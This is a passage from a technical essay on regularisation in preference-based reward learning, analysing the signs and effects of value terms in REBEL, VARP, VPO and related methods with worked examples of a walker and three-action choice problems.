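The term is cheap to compute. Its gradient is

$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\,\nabla_\nu r_\nu(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

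An algorithm can estimate the added term's gradient by running the policy for a few episodes, passing every visited state and action through the reward model, and summing the discounted gradients. It doesn't need to differentiate the policy. Discounting gives earlier steps more weight. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 of a walker's 1,000 steps carry about 63% of the total weight, so the term mostly depends on how the walker begins an episode.

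Chakraborty and colleagues give two reasons for adding the term. The first is continuity. They argue that if the current policy still earns a high return, the new reward can't be very different from the one that produced this policy. The second is that the agent must be able to learn from the reward. They describe a robot whose designer places the goal so far from the starting point that the robot never reaches it, and so never receives a reward to learn from. The robot could learn to reach a goal halfway there.

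### From a bilevel problem to a single value

The January 2025 version adds a derivation. Chakraborty and colleagues start from PARL's bilevel problem, in which the comparisons come from the best-response policy, and simplify it in five steps.

1. They treat the policy as a free variable and require it to earn as much learned reward as the best response. Written as a constraint, the value gap V(π_θ\*(ν)) − V(π_θ) must not exceed zero. No policy can beat the best response, so the gap must be exactly zero.
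2. They use the envelope theorem to differentiate the best response's value without second derivatives.
3. They replace the constraint with a penalty, λ times the value gap. This is the value penalty that Shen and colleagues use.
4. They assume that rewards are never negative, "without loss of generality". The policy's own value V(π_θ) is then never negative either, so removing it from the gap can only make the penalty larger.
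5. What remains is the misfit plus λ times the value of the best response:

$$L(\nu)=L_{\text{up}}+\lambda\,V_{r_\nu}(\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)})$$

This term is pessimistic, the opposite of the first version's.

The envelope theorem says how the maximum of a function changes when something other than the maximised variable changes. A change in the reward affects the best response's value directly, because the same behaviour now earns a different amount, and indirectly, because the best response itself changes:

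$$\nabla_\nu V_{r_\nu}(\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)})=\underbrace{\nabla_\nu V_{r_\nu}(\pi_\theta)\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*(\nu)}}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\nabla_\nu\theta^*(\nu)\,\nabla_\theta V_{r_\nu}(\pi_\theta)\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*(\nu)}}_{\text{through the policy}}$$

At the optimum, ∇_θ V is zero, so the second part disappears, along with the matrix that made PARL's gradient so demanding to compute. For example, if striding earns 3 and shuffling earns 1, the best policy is to stride. Raising the reward for striding by 0.1 raises the best value by 0.1, and the agent gains nothing by changing its policy.

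The theorem requires the policy to maximise the same quantity that appears in the loss. REBEL's value contains only rewards, while soft actor-critic maximises rewards plus an entropy bonus. In the choice between two gaits, with an entropy weight of 1 and a reward difference of 2.94, the policy strides 95% of the time. The direct part therefore gives 0.95 as the derivative of the value with respect to the reward for striding. The correct derivative is about 1.09, because a higher reward also makes the policy stride more often. The error is modest here, and a smaller bonus would reduce it.

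### The algorithm as run

Computing the best response would mean training a policy to the optimum for every candidate reward, so REBEL's algorithm evaluates the term at the current policy instead. It follows PEBBLE's loop except in the reward update, where each gradient step uses the current policy's expected return as well as the misfit on a batch of labelled pairs. With λ = 0 the algorithm is meant to reduce to PEBBLE, although REBEL's pseudocode leaves out PEBBLE's relabelling of old experience.

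If the current policy is optimal for the old reward, it is also the best response, so the envelope theorem justifies the first gradient step of an update. The approximation gets worse as the reward changes. Suppose the walker lunges at every step for a learned reward of 1, while shuffling would earn 0.8. With γ = 0.99, the discounted values are about 100 and 80. If the update lowers the reward for lunging to 0.2, the current policy's value falls by 80, but the best response switches to shuffling and its value falls by only 20. A pessimistic term evaluated at the current policy therefore still favours lowering the reward for lunging after it drops below 0.8, even though the best response no longer lunges.

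### The missing half of the gap

Removing V(π_θ) in step 4 changes the problem, although the step is described as "without loss of generality". The gradient of the full gap has two terms that cancel once the policy is optimal, so the full penalty doesn't affect the reward at the solution. The truncated penalty keeps only the best response's term, so nothing cancels it and the penalty still affects the reward there.

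In the two-gait example, people prefer striding to shuffling 95 to 5, so the true difference in reward is 2.94. The learned reward is fixed at 0 for shuffling and is Δ for striding, and the policy always strides. The derivative of the misfit with respect to Δ is P − 0.95, where P is the predicted preference for striding. Adding a value term with weight λ = 0.04 moves the minimum as follows.

| Added to the misfit | Predicted preference for striding | Learned difference Δ |
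|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or the full value gap with an optimal policy | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| +0.04 times the policy value | 0.91 | 2.31 |
| −0.04 times the policy value | 0.99 | 4.60 |

With the optimistic sign, the loss has no finite minimum at any weight of 0.05 or more, because only the 5% of answers that favour shuffling keep Δ from growing, and their effect is too weak to offset such a weight. With a scripted teacher that never errs, no answers favour shuffling, so an optimistic term of any weight makes Δ grow without limit unless the network bounds it. In that case, a pessimistic term with λ = 0.04 stops Δ at about 3.18, whereas with the misfit alone it would grow without limit.

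λ also changes its meaning. In the penalty method of Shen and colleagues, a larger λ brings the solution closer to that of the original bilevel problem. In the truncated version, a larger λ takes the learned reward further from the one that best explains the comparisons.

Removing V(π_θ) from the joint problem also removes the term that pushed the policy toward higher reward. θ then appears only in the upper-level misfit, through the pairs that the policy produces, so the simplified objective no longer enforces the constraint that the derivation started from. REBEL's algorithm still trains a sensible policy, but only because it runs ordinary policy training as a separate step.

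One can defend step 4 as minimising an upper bound on the gap, though the bound is very loose near the solution. With non-negative rewards, the best response's value is at least as large as the gap, so a low value guarantees a small gap. But if the best response is worth 60, the bound is 60 whether the policy is worth 55 (a gap of 5) or 60 (a gap of 0).

### A constant that the comparisons cannot limit

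Comparisons of equal-length segments can't detect a constant c added to every step's reward, but the policy value changes with it:

$$V_{r+c}(\pi)=V_r(\pi)+c\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

For γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, the last term is almost exactly 100c. With λ = 0.01, adding 1 to every reward therefore changes the total loss by 1, because the preference loss on equal-length segments stays the same. The total loss falls without bound as c goes to minus infinity if the added term is pessimistic, or to plus infinity if it is optimistic. The full value gap doesn't have this problem, because the constant adds the same 100c to both values and cancels.

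The rewards need a lower bound if the term is pessimistic and an upper bound if it is optimistic. The non-negative rewards in REBEL's later version would provide the lower bound if the network enforced them. Neither version of REBEL states an upper bound or subtracts a baseline.

In practice the reward network may solve the problem. PEBBLE passes the network's outputs through tanh, which keeps them between −1 and 1, and REBEL would do the same if it really reduces to PEBBLE at λ = 0. The discounted value would then stay between −100 and 100. But the outputs could be negative, contrary to the assumption in step 4. Adding 1 to every output would fix this without changing the fit or the gradient of the value term. In this sense, assuming non-negative rewards loses no generality. However, the fix would also raise the upper bound by up to 100 while leaving the gap unchanged, so the bound, already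 loose, would become looser.

Bounding the reward model's outputs with tanh stops the drift only at the edge of the range, where tanh is nearly flat. Its slope is 1 at an output of 0 but about 0.1 at −0.95, so a new label that contradicts the model produces a gradient about a tenth as large in the layers below. The model may therefore respond more slowly to new labels. Outputs near the edge can still differ enough to fit the comparisons, since a difference of 2.94 between two 50-step segments is only 0.06 per step.

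The drift also affects policy training. A shift of 0.1 per step between two reward updates moves every long-run value by about 10, and the network that estimates these values has to adjust before its estimates are useful again. In tasks that can end early, the constant shift can also change which policy is best. Normalising the reward model's outputs to a mean of zero before policy training, as Christiano and colleagues did, would protect the policy from the shift but wouldn't stop the reward model from drifting.

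Subtracting the value of a fixed reference policy, also measured under the learned reward, addresses the cause, because any constant added to the reward then cancels, as it does in the gap between two compared trajectories. This is enough to keep a pessimistic loss from falling forever if the term uses the best response, which is never worth less than the reference. A pessimistic term that uses the current policy can still fall without limit. For example, if the walker lunges, the reference policy never does, and no comparison includes a lunge, nothing stops the reward for lunging from falling. An optimistic term can likewise raise that reward indefinitely, even with a baseline. Optimistic terms and pessimistic terms that use the current policy therefore also need bounded outputs or a penalty on the network's weights.

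### VARP

The same research group used the optimistic form again in *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), fifteen months after the first version of REBEL. VARP replaces the human judge with a vision-language model. Such models had compared robot episodes by their final camera images, which don't show how the robot got there. VARP draws the path of the robot's gripper on top of the final image, in a colour that darkens with time. Given two such images, the model first outputs a description of how well each meets the goal and then a preference. The algorithm discards pairs for which the model gives no preference.

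VARP's reward loss is

$$L(\nu)=\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)\in D}\ell_\nu(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t r_\nu(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where ℓ_ν is again the cross-entropy loss for one pair. The algorithm minimises this loss, relabels the stored experience with the new reward, trains the policy with soft actor-critic and repeats.

Two details make VARP's λ hard to compare with REBEL's. VARP doesn't discount the return, so adding a constant c to the reward changes the return of a 1,000-step episode by 1,000c instead of 100c. It also sums the misfit over all comparisons instead of averaging it, so the return's influence relative to the comparisons shrinks as labels accumulate. With PEBBLE's schedule for the walker, that influence after the last labelling session would be a tenth of what it was after the first.

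The added term favours higher rewards for whatever the agent currently does, even if it fails. Suppose a robot arm misses the drawer handle in every episode and its learned return is 10. Giving those same movements a return of 20 lowers the loss by 10λ, and only a comparison in which the failure loses can prevent this. The effect is no stronger when the return is low, because the term is linear in the return, so going from 200 to 210 lowers the loss by as much as going from 10 to 20. Singh and colleagues write correctly that the term grows when the agent's return is small, but it doesn't follow, as they claim, that this stops the reward model from giving large rewards to unsuccessful behaviour. To do that, the term would have to depend on which episodes failed, and in VARP that information comes only from the labels.

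### Which sign did the authors print?

The formulas differ between versions, and in places the prose does not match the formula next to it. The table shows each formula converted to a loss to be minimised.

| Formula | Added to the misfit | Effect on the learned return |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL, first version, equation 5 | −λ × value of the current policy | Raises it |
| REBEL, an intermediate version, equation 7 | −λ × (value of the best response − value of the policy) | Raises the best response's, lowers the policy's |
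| REBEL, January 2025, equation 9 | +λ × value of the best response | Lowers it |
| REBEL, January 2025, equation 10 | +λ × policy value | Lowers it |
| VARP, equation 4 | −λ × undiscounted return of the current policy | Raises it |

Some of these signs are almost certainly misprints. The intermediate version chooses both the reward and the policy to maximise the fit plus λ times the value gap. Taken literally, this would train the policy to earn as little as possible, since a worse policy widens the gap. The λ term needs the opposite sign to act as a penalty on the gap.

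Equation 10 of the January 2025 version minimises the log-likelihood of people's choices plus the value term, so a literal implementation would learn to contradict every label. The log-likelihood is presumably missing a minus sign, and restoring it gives the pessimistic loss in the table. But the accompanying text still describes the value term as favouring rewards under which the policy's expected return is higher, which is what the first version's formula does.

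The pseudocode doesn't resolve the conflict. In the first version, the reward update refers to equation 2, which is the policy's objective and contains no comparisons. In the later version, the instruction is to minimise equation 9, which is a maximisation. A programmer who noticed this could either maximise the equation as printed, which lowers the learned return, or keep the minimisation and reverse only the sign of the log-likelihood, which raises it. Both programs would fit the comparisons, so the mistake would be easy to miss.

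### Two halves of one quantity

Both signs make sense as parts of the value gap. Written for the policy from the previous round, the full penalty is

$$\lambda\left[V_{r_\nu}(\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)})-V_{r_\nu}(\pi_k)\right]$$

The second half, −λV(π_k), is the optimistic term in REBEL's first version, and the first half is the pessimistic term in the later version. The later algorithm approximates the best response by π_k, so its term becomes +λV(π_k), the exact negative of the original. If the algorithm kept both halves and used the same approximation, they would cancel and leave PEBBLE.

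The full gap also expresses the continuity argument better than either of its terms alone. It is zero exactly when the old policy is still optimal under the new reward, so penalising it discourages reward changes that overturn everything the agent has learned because of a few new labels. A high return for π_k alone doesn't guarantee that π_k is still close to optimal. Adding 1 to every reward raises that return by 100 but leaves the gap unchanged. If a walker shuffles, a reward that doubles the score for shuffling but multiplies the score for striding by ten also raises its return, while making its gait far from optimal. Penalising the gap also has a drawback. If people have just said that walking on one leg is bad, a penalty that favours keeping the current gait delays the correction.

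The argument from learnability supports a weaker claim than the one Chakraborty and colleagues make. If several rewards explain the comparisons equally well, it is reasonable to prefer one under which the robot sometimes earns something, because a reward it never receives can't guide it. But a high return is a poor measure of how well a reward guides learning. A constant reward can produce any return, yet it gives the robot nothing to learn from. Moving the goal closer also changes the task, since the robot may learn to stop halfway. Potential shaping can reward progress towards the distant goal without changing which policies are optimal.

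Neither REBEL nor VARP appears to have public code, and REBEL leaves its hyperparameters to a supplement, so outsiders can't check which sign the experiments used. The optimistic sign seems more likely, since both the first REBEL formula and the VARP formula have it, and the prose of the January 2025 version still describes it. If so, the derivation supports a different algorithm from the one that produced the results. The original runs' logs could settle the question if they recorded the average predicted reward on the current policy's own steps. If the network bounds its outputs, this average should drift towards the upper bound with an optimistic term and towards the lower bound with a pessimistic one.

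## Should the added term lower or raise the reward of the learned policy?

The versions of REBEL differ in whether the value term raises or lowers the learned return and in which policy the term evaluates. The same sign can push an agent towards or away from untested behaviour, depending on which policy is evaluated.

Suppose an agent chooses once between striding (A), shuffling (B) and lunging (C). People prefer A to B in 80% of comparisons, and nobody has compared C with anything. With plenty of labels and no regulariser, the reward model learns a gap between A and B of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The comparisons determine only this gap, so we can set the mean reward of A and B to zero, which puts A at 0.69 and B at −0.69. The reward for C depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Suppose it is 0.5, and that the network can output anything from −3 to 3. The agent then chooses A.

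Now add the value of a policy that plays A, measured relative to the mean of A and B. If Δ is the gap between A and B, this value is Δ/2. With the pessimistic sign, the loss is

$$L(\Delta)=-0.8\log P-0.2\log(1-P)+\lambda\,\frac{\Delta}{2},\qquad P=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\Delta)}$$

The derivative of the misfit with respect to Δ is P − 0.8, so the loss is lowest where

$$P-0.8+\frac{\lambda}{2}=0$$

With λ = 0.2, the predicted preference for A is 0.7 and the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The optimistic sign changes +λ/2 to −λ/2, which raises the predicted preference to 0.9 and the gap to ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

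### Combining the sign with the policy

The table shows the rewards that minimise the loss for each combination, with λ = 0.2 and a current policy that plays A.

| | Term uses the current policy | Term uses the best-response policy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic (raises the value) | A rises to 1.10 and C stays at 0.5. The agent keeps playing A. | C rises to the ceiling of 3 and A stays at 0.69. The agent tries C. |
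| Pessimistic (lowers the value) | A falls to 0.42 and C stays at 0.5. The agent switches to C. | A falls to 0.42 and C falls to 0.42 or lower. The agent keeps playing A. |

Raising the current policy's value, as REBEL's first version and VARP do, favours what the agent already does. The agent would now choose C only if it scored above 1.10, compared with 0.69 before.

Lowering the current policy's value lowers only the reward for A. A's reward drops below C's, so this seemingly cautious step moves the agent to C, the one behaviour that nobody has judged. The next update evaluates a policy that plays C and can lower C's reward all the way to −3, because no comparison constrains that reward, but by then the agent has already played C.

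Raising the best response's value encourages exploration. A higher reward for C doesn't worsen the fit, so the loss keeps falling until C's reward reaches the ceiling. An algorithm that follows the gradient can miss this minimum because A is the best response at the start, so the gradient raises only A's reward and the algorithm ends up with the rewards in the top left cell. An entropy bonus or KL penalty helps because the best response then gives every behaviour some probability, so the gradient also raises C's reward.

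Lowering the best response's value makes the learner cautious about C before the agent tries it. The term lowers whichever reward is highest. The comparisons stop A's reward from falling below 0.42, but nothing keeps C's reward up. At the minimum, C can still tie with A. However, C's reward could fall to −3 without worsening the fit, while lowering A's further would worsen it. A learner that chooses the policy with the best worst case therefore chooses A.

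In this example the three rewards are separate numbers. A real network computes them from shared weights, so changing the reward for A can also change the reward for C, in a direction that is hard to predict.

### A fixed weight distorts the gap for ever

The condition P = 0.8 − λ/2 doesn't contain the number of comparisons, N. If the loss averages the misfit over the comparisons, as REBEL's does, and λ stays at 0.2, the predicted preference is 0.7 with a thousand labels or a million.

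The distortion disappears if λ shrinks as labels accumulate, and a natural rate is λ = 1/√N. The pessimistic term then shifts the predicted preference by 0.5/√N, which stays in proportion to the standard error of the observed preference, √(0.8 × 0.2/N) = 0.4/√N. With 100 comparisons the predicted preference is 0.75 with a standard error of 0.04, and with 10,000 it is 0.795 with a standard error of 0.004.

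In VARP's summed loss, a constant λ makes the distortion shrink as 1/N, faster than the sampling error does. The term therefore soon has almost no effect on the reward for behaviour that people have compared many times, but it still has full effect on the reward for behaviour that nobody has compared.

### Why a fixed dataset calls for pessimism

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that fitting the comparisons well is not enough to get a good policy. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, that the weights are bounded, and that they sum to zero, which fixes the constant. The plain fit then approaches the true weights in the directions that the data cover. Yet there are problems in which the policy that is greedy for the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average,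 for every number of comparisons n above one. Under the same coverage assumption, a pessimistic fit gives a policy whose shortfall is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The failure is plausible in a variation on the example with A, B and C, where one comparison pairs C with A and all the others pair A with B. If people prefer A to C 80% of the time, C has a 20% chance of winning its only comparison. If C wins, the plain fit gives it the highest reward the network allows, and the agent plays C, whose true reward is 1.39 lower than A's. The average loss is about 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.28, however many times people compare A with B.

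A pessimistic best-response term prevents this. In the averaged loss, one comparison can raise C's reward with a gradient of at most 1/n, while the term lowers it with a gradient of λ as long as C scores highest. Any λ above 1/n, such as 1/√n for n > 1, is therefore enough to bring C's reward down to A's.

### One loss with two signs

Pessimism is right for a fixed dataset because nobody will correct a mistake about C. If new labels keep arriving, a mistake about C can be useful, since it leads the agent to try C and people to judge it. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, build both cases into one method for language models, VPO. Its reward loss is

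$$L(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_r(i)\;\mp\;\alpha\,J^*(r),\qquad J^*(r)=\max_\pi\left\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right\}$$

where ℓ_r(i) is the cross-entropy loss for comparison i. The minus sign is for online learning, in which each round brings new labels, and the plus sign is for offline learning from a fixed dataset. J\* is the value of the best response, including its KL penalty, so VPO covers the right-hand column of the table.

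VPO also fixes the undetermined constant by allowing only rewards whose average under a chosen calibration policy is zero. If that policy picks A and B half the time each, this is the condition that put A's reward at 0.69 and B's at −0.69.

The calibration condition also makes J\* easy to compute. For the best response π_r, the quantity r − β log(π_r/π_ref) is the same for every response to a given prompt. An algorithm can therefore average it over any policy's responses, and under the calibration policy the reward part averages zero. What remains is

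$$J^*(r)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\pi_r-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

The optimistic sign moves the policy away from the calibration policy's responses, and the pessimistic sign moves it towards them. The algorithm can therefore train the policy directly, as DPO does.

For the online case, Cen and colleagues prove that total regret over T rounds grows as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so average regret per round falls as 1/√T. They keep the weight α constant during a run and set it roughly proportional to √T. For the offline case, they set α = √N, equivalent to λ = 1/√N in the averaged loss, and prove that the shortfall shrinks as 1/√N. Both proofs assume that the reward is linear in known features and include the KL penalty in the regret.

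The constants in these bounds are large. The online bound contains the factor exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward's weights. For C = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is exp(12), about 160,000. The offline bound depends on how well the comparisons cover both the optimal policy and the policy VPO learns. The second requirement is awkward because nobody knows the learned policy in advance.

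Experimental results on simple choice problems, averaged over 50 runs, match the theory. With new labels, the optimistic version had slightly higher regret than a plain fit for the first 100 rounds but lower regret in the long run. With fixed data, the pessimistic version was consistently closer to the optimum.

On language models, the evidence for pessimism is clearer than the evidence for optimism. Cen and colleagues trained three models on a fixed set of science questions. DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 training iterations, while pessimistic VPO kept its accuracy. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model online for three rounds, using new labels from another model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which scores answers against those of a strong model, optimistic VPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 22.5% after the first round, compared with 20.5% for DPO. After the third round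 the two were almost level, at 22.15% and 22.19%. On MT-Bench, VPO ended slightly ahead, at 7.61 against 7.46. Optimism may have sped up early learning, but these figures show little lasting advantage.

### When should the sign change?

Labels must correct the errors that optimism introduces, and a large λ can slow this correction. Suppose the agent has tried C, and people prefer A to C 80% of the time. If λ stays at 0.2 in the averaged loss, minimising the optimistic loss still gives C a higher reward than A until more than a third of all comparisons are between C and A. With λ = 1/√N for N comparisons, the necessary share is about 1.7/√N, so 17 comparisons out of 100 are enough, or 167 out of 10,000.

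By this argument, PEBBLE's reward model should be optimistic while there are labelling sessions to come and pessimistic after the last one. An optimistic final update could leave the agent lunging at the ceiling, with no further labels to correct it. This is an inference, and the VPO experiments tested each sign in a separate setting without switching between them. On a physical robot, even early optimism may be too risky, because the robot has to lunge before people can label the lunge.

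The terms in REBEL's first version and VARP make the agent less likely to try C, so they do not provide the benefit that this theory attributes to optimism. If they help, they must do so in some other way.

### How a pessimistic reward becomes imitation

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from the worst case. For each policy, they find the reward that minimises the misfit plus λ times the policy's value, and then choose the policy for which this minimum is highest. They measure the policy's value relative to a baseline policy, since comparisons reveal only differences, and subtract a KL penalty. The problem then simplifies in four steps:

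1. Swap the order, so that the algorithm first finds the best policy for each reward and then minimises over rewards. This gives the same answer if the set of possible rewards satisfies a condition similar to convexity.
2. Use the known formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Its value is β log Z, where Z is the number that makes the policy's probabilities sum to 1.
3. Write the reward as β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, as DPO does. The two log Z terms cancel, because the baseline's reward enters with a minus sign.
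4. Drop the terms that do not depend on the trained policy.

What remains is a loss for the policy:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)-\lambda\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta\right]$$

The second term is the ordinary loss for imitating the baseline policy. Developers of language models already use this loss to train on example answers, so adding the pessimistic regulariser takes almost no new code.

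In the example with A, B and C, suppose the reference policy plays all three equally often, β = 1, and the baseline plays A and B half the time each. Putting any probability on C reduces the probabilities of A and B, which raises the imitation loss without improving the fit, so the trained policy never plays C. It plays A 75% of the time and B 25%, and the predicted preference for A is also 0.75. This is less distortion than the earlier 0.7, because the policy no longer plays A every time.

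A suitable choice of baseline can reduce the distortion further. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset, which in this example are A 80% of the time and B 20%. With β = 1, imitating these responses and fitting the comparisons lead to the same policy, so the predicted preference is exactly 0.8 and C still gets no probability. But at β = 0.1, DPO alone would choose A about a million times as often as B, while imitation alone would choose it four times as often, and the predicted preference drops to 0.76.

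Without the imitation term, DPO leaves C undetermined. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single comparison, in which a beats b and nobody has compared c. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of b's probability to a's, so it reaches its minimum when b has zero probability, even if c has a probability of one half.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, observed a similar effect in a small language model. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" and built comparisons from five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's single most likely answer. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer. This isn't necessarily harmful, but it shows that training on comparisons can also raise the probability of an answer that wasn't in any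 of them.

Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall of the pessimistic policy falls as 1/√N when λ and β both shrink at that rate. Unlike the bound for VPO, theirs requires the comparisons to cover only the policy they want to match, and it applies to general reward models as well as linear ones. The weakness is again the constant, which includes the factor (1 + exp(R))² if rewards lie between 0 and R. For R = 5, this factor is about 22,000. Even if every other factor in the main term were as small as possible, it would take roughly 200 million comparisons to bring the bound below 1. The theorem is therefore useful for choosing the form of the loss and the rate at which λ should shrink, but not for deciding how many labels to buy.

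The swap in step 1 is also less well justified for neural networks than for linear rewards, because the rewards a given network can represent may not satisfy the condition. If they don't, the simplified loss may still work well, but the proof doesn't cover it.

### Pessimism on control tasks

In most of this theory, a language model makes one choice per prompt, whereas a robot makes thousands of choices that affect one another. Zhu and colleagues extend their pessimistic guarantee to tasks with many steps, where they sum the features along each trajectory. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a pessimistic algorithm, APPO, on such tasks. APPO learns only from recorded behaviour and comparisons, and a single weight λ balances its adversarial loss against a loss on pairs of trajectories.

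*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests its method, APPO, on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. APPO matched or outperformed earlier methods on almost every dataset and performed reliably with 100 to 2,000 preference comparisons. It has only one weight to tune, while the other methods tested have at least two.

On two tasks, turning a dial and pressing a button behind a wall, APPO outperformed a policy trained on the true reward, even with only 100 comparisons. A learned reward can't be more accurate than the true one, so the advantage must come from something else. APPO's policy training may be more cautious about behaviour missing from the recordings, or the learned reward may be easier to learn from, as with the learned advantage function that Knox and colleagues studied. APPO's results therefore support the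 method as a whole, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from making the reward pessimistic.

### Restraining the policy instead

A pessimistic reward can have the same effect as a restrained policy, as the imitation loss shows. But the usual KL penalty in language-model training protects against C only if the reference policy rarely plays C. The penalty does not depend on which behaviours people have compared.

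With rewards of 0.69, −0.69 and 0.5, β = 1 and a reference that plays A, B and C equally often, the best policy plays C 40% of the time. If the reference plays C only 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B, the best policy plays C 1.3% of the time. Even then, this would rise to 14% if the reward model gave C the maximum reward of 3. A KL penalty therefore works best when the comparisons come from the reference policy, because people have then rarely judged the behaviour that the reference rarely produces.

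The direction of the KL divergence matters too. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is large when the trained policy does things that the reference rarely does, but it stays limited even if the policy gives up B entirely, so the policy may do so. The imitation loss corresponds to KL(π_base ‖ π), which is large when the trained policy stops doing things that the baseline does, and it grows without limit as the policy's probability of B approaches zero.

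A penalty on a robot's actions can stay small even when its behaviour changes greatly. Suppose the reference walker falls on its first step in 1% of episodes and then lies on the ground for the remaining steps. A new policy falls on the first step every time and otherwise acts exactly like the reference. The walker now spends almost all its time on the ground instead of 1%, but the KL divergence between the two policies, summed over an episode, is only ln 100 ≈ 4.6, or less than 0.005 per step over 1,000 steps.

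A limit on how often the policy visits each state and action would detect this. Write d_ref for the reference policy's visit frequencies, with d_π and e as in the earlier bound on the reward model's error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[e]\le\mathbb{E}_{d_{\text{ref}}}[e]+\sqrt{\chi^2(d_\pi\,\|\,d_{\text{ref}})}\;\mathrm{sd}_{d_{\text{ref}}}(e),\qquad\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)^2}{d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1$$

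where sd is the standard deviation of the error over the reference policy's steps. This bounds how far the model can overrate the new policy in terms of errors on familiar behaviour. In the falling example, χ² is about 99. If the designer limits χ² to 1, the walker can spend at most 11% of its time on the ground. If the reward model overrates lying on the ground by 1 per step and is right elsewhere, the average error is then at most 0.11 per step instead of nearly 1.

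The drawback is that visit frequencies are harder to measure than action probabilities. The policy network gives the probability of an action directly, but an algorithm has to use samples of a policy's behaviour to estimate how often it reaches a state. One way is to train a classifier to tell the two policies' steps apart and convert its predictions into ratios of visit frequencies. The classifier can be wrong, and like the reward model, it's least reliable on unfamiliar behaviour.

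### Building a reference from demonstrations

If no reference policy exists, demonstrations can provide one. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses the following method:

1. Train a policy to imitate the demonstrations. This is called behaviour cloning.
2. Run the cloned policy to generate pairs of trajectories, and have people compare them.
3. Fit a reward model to the comparisons in the usual way, without any pessimistic term.
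4. Train the final policy on this reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the clone.

The same policy produces the comparisons and limits the training, so the final policy stays close to behaviour that people have judged. The paper presents the KL penalty as a substitute for pessimism in the reward.

When the true reward is available for training, the shortfall of the final policy has a simple bound:

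$$V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{expert}}+\varepsilon_{\text{train}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{expert}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{clone}})$$

Here λ is the weight of the KL penalty, ε_expert is how far the demonstrator falls short of the optimum, and ε_train is the error left by policy training. The KL divergence, summed over an episode, measures how poorly the clone imitates the demonstrator. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N_E, where N_E is the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations therefore allow a stronger penalty, which makes policy training easier. Ignoring logarithmic factors, doubling the number of demonstrations halves the experience the agent needs to reach a given accuracy.

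When the reward comes from comparisons, the same rate holds only if both datasets are large enough. The number of demonstrations must grow with the square of the episode length, which is a million for the walker's 1,000-step episodes. The required number of comparisons depends on a factor that increases as the flattest part of the preference curve gets flatter. This factor is about 22,000 for the Bradley-Terry model when summed rewards can differ by up to 10. The guarantee also covers only finite or linear problems, so it does not apply to the walker.

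With that many demonstrations, reward learning may be unnecessary. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* notes that if the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, the clone alone is about as good as the final policy. Comparisons help when the demonstrator is inconsistent and imperfect, as people controlling robots probably usually are.

### Does robotics lack a reference policy?

Chakraborty and colleagues introduced REBEL's value term because they saw no pretrained robot policy that a KL penalty could use as its reference. This is fair for the simulated walker. REBEL's loop begins with a policy pretrained only to produce varied movement. A strong KL penalty towards that policy would keep the walker moving almost at random, and a weak one would offer little protection. Demonstrations of walking are also hard to obtain.

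The claim that robotics lacks a reference policy is no longer true in general. Developers now pretrain policies for robot arms on large collections of recorded demonstrations, and such a policy can serve as a reference for a related task. The bound for demonstrations doesn't depend on behaviour cloning. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* points out that the bound could hold for any earlier policy that is close enough to a nearly optimal one.

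Whether a pretrained robot policy is close enough to a good policy depends on the task and the robot. The KL divergence from a good policy to the reference is infinite if the good policy takes an action that the reference never takes, and a policy trained on one arm may be nearly useless on another. Some pretrained policies produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, so calculating the probability of a given action takes a lot of computation. In that case, designers can limit which states the learned policy visits, or, if the learned policy's action probabilities can be computed, use the imitation loss on the pretrained policy's recorded actions.

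Designers without a reference policy can still use a pessimistic best-response term, so they don't have to use the current policy's value as a regulariser. The term needs a baseline, which the compared segments can provide, just as the mean of A and B did in the example. The designer subtracts the average learned reward per step on those segments from the policy's average reward per step. The term then lowers the reward for behaviour that scores higher than what people have seen.

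## What can be regularised without reference to the policy?

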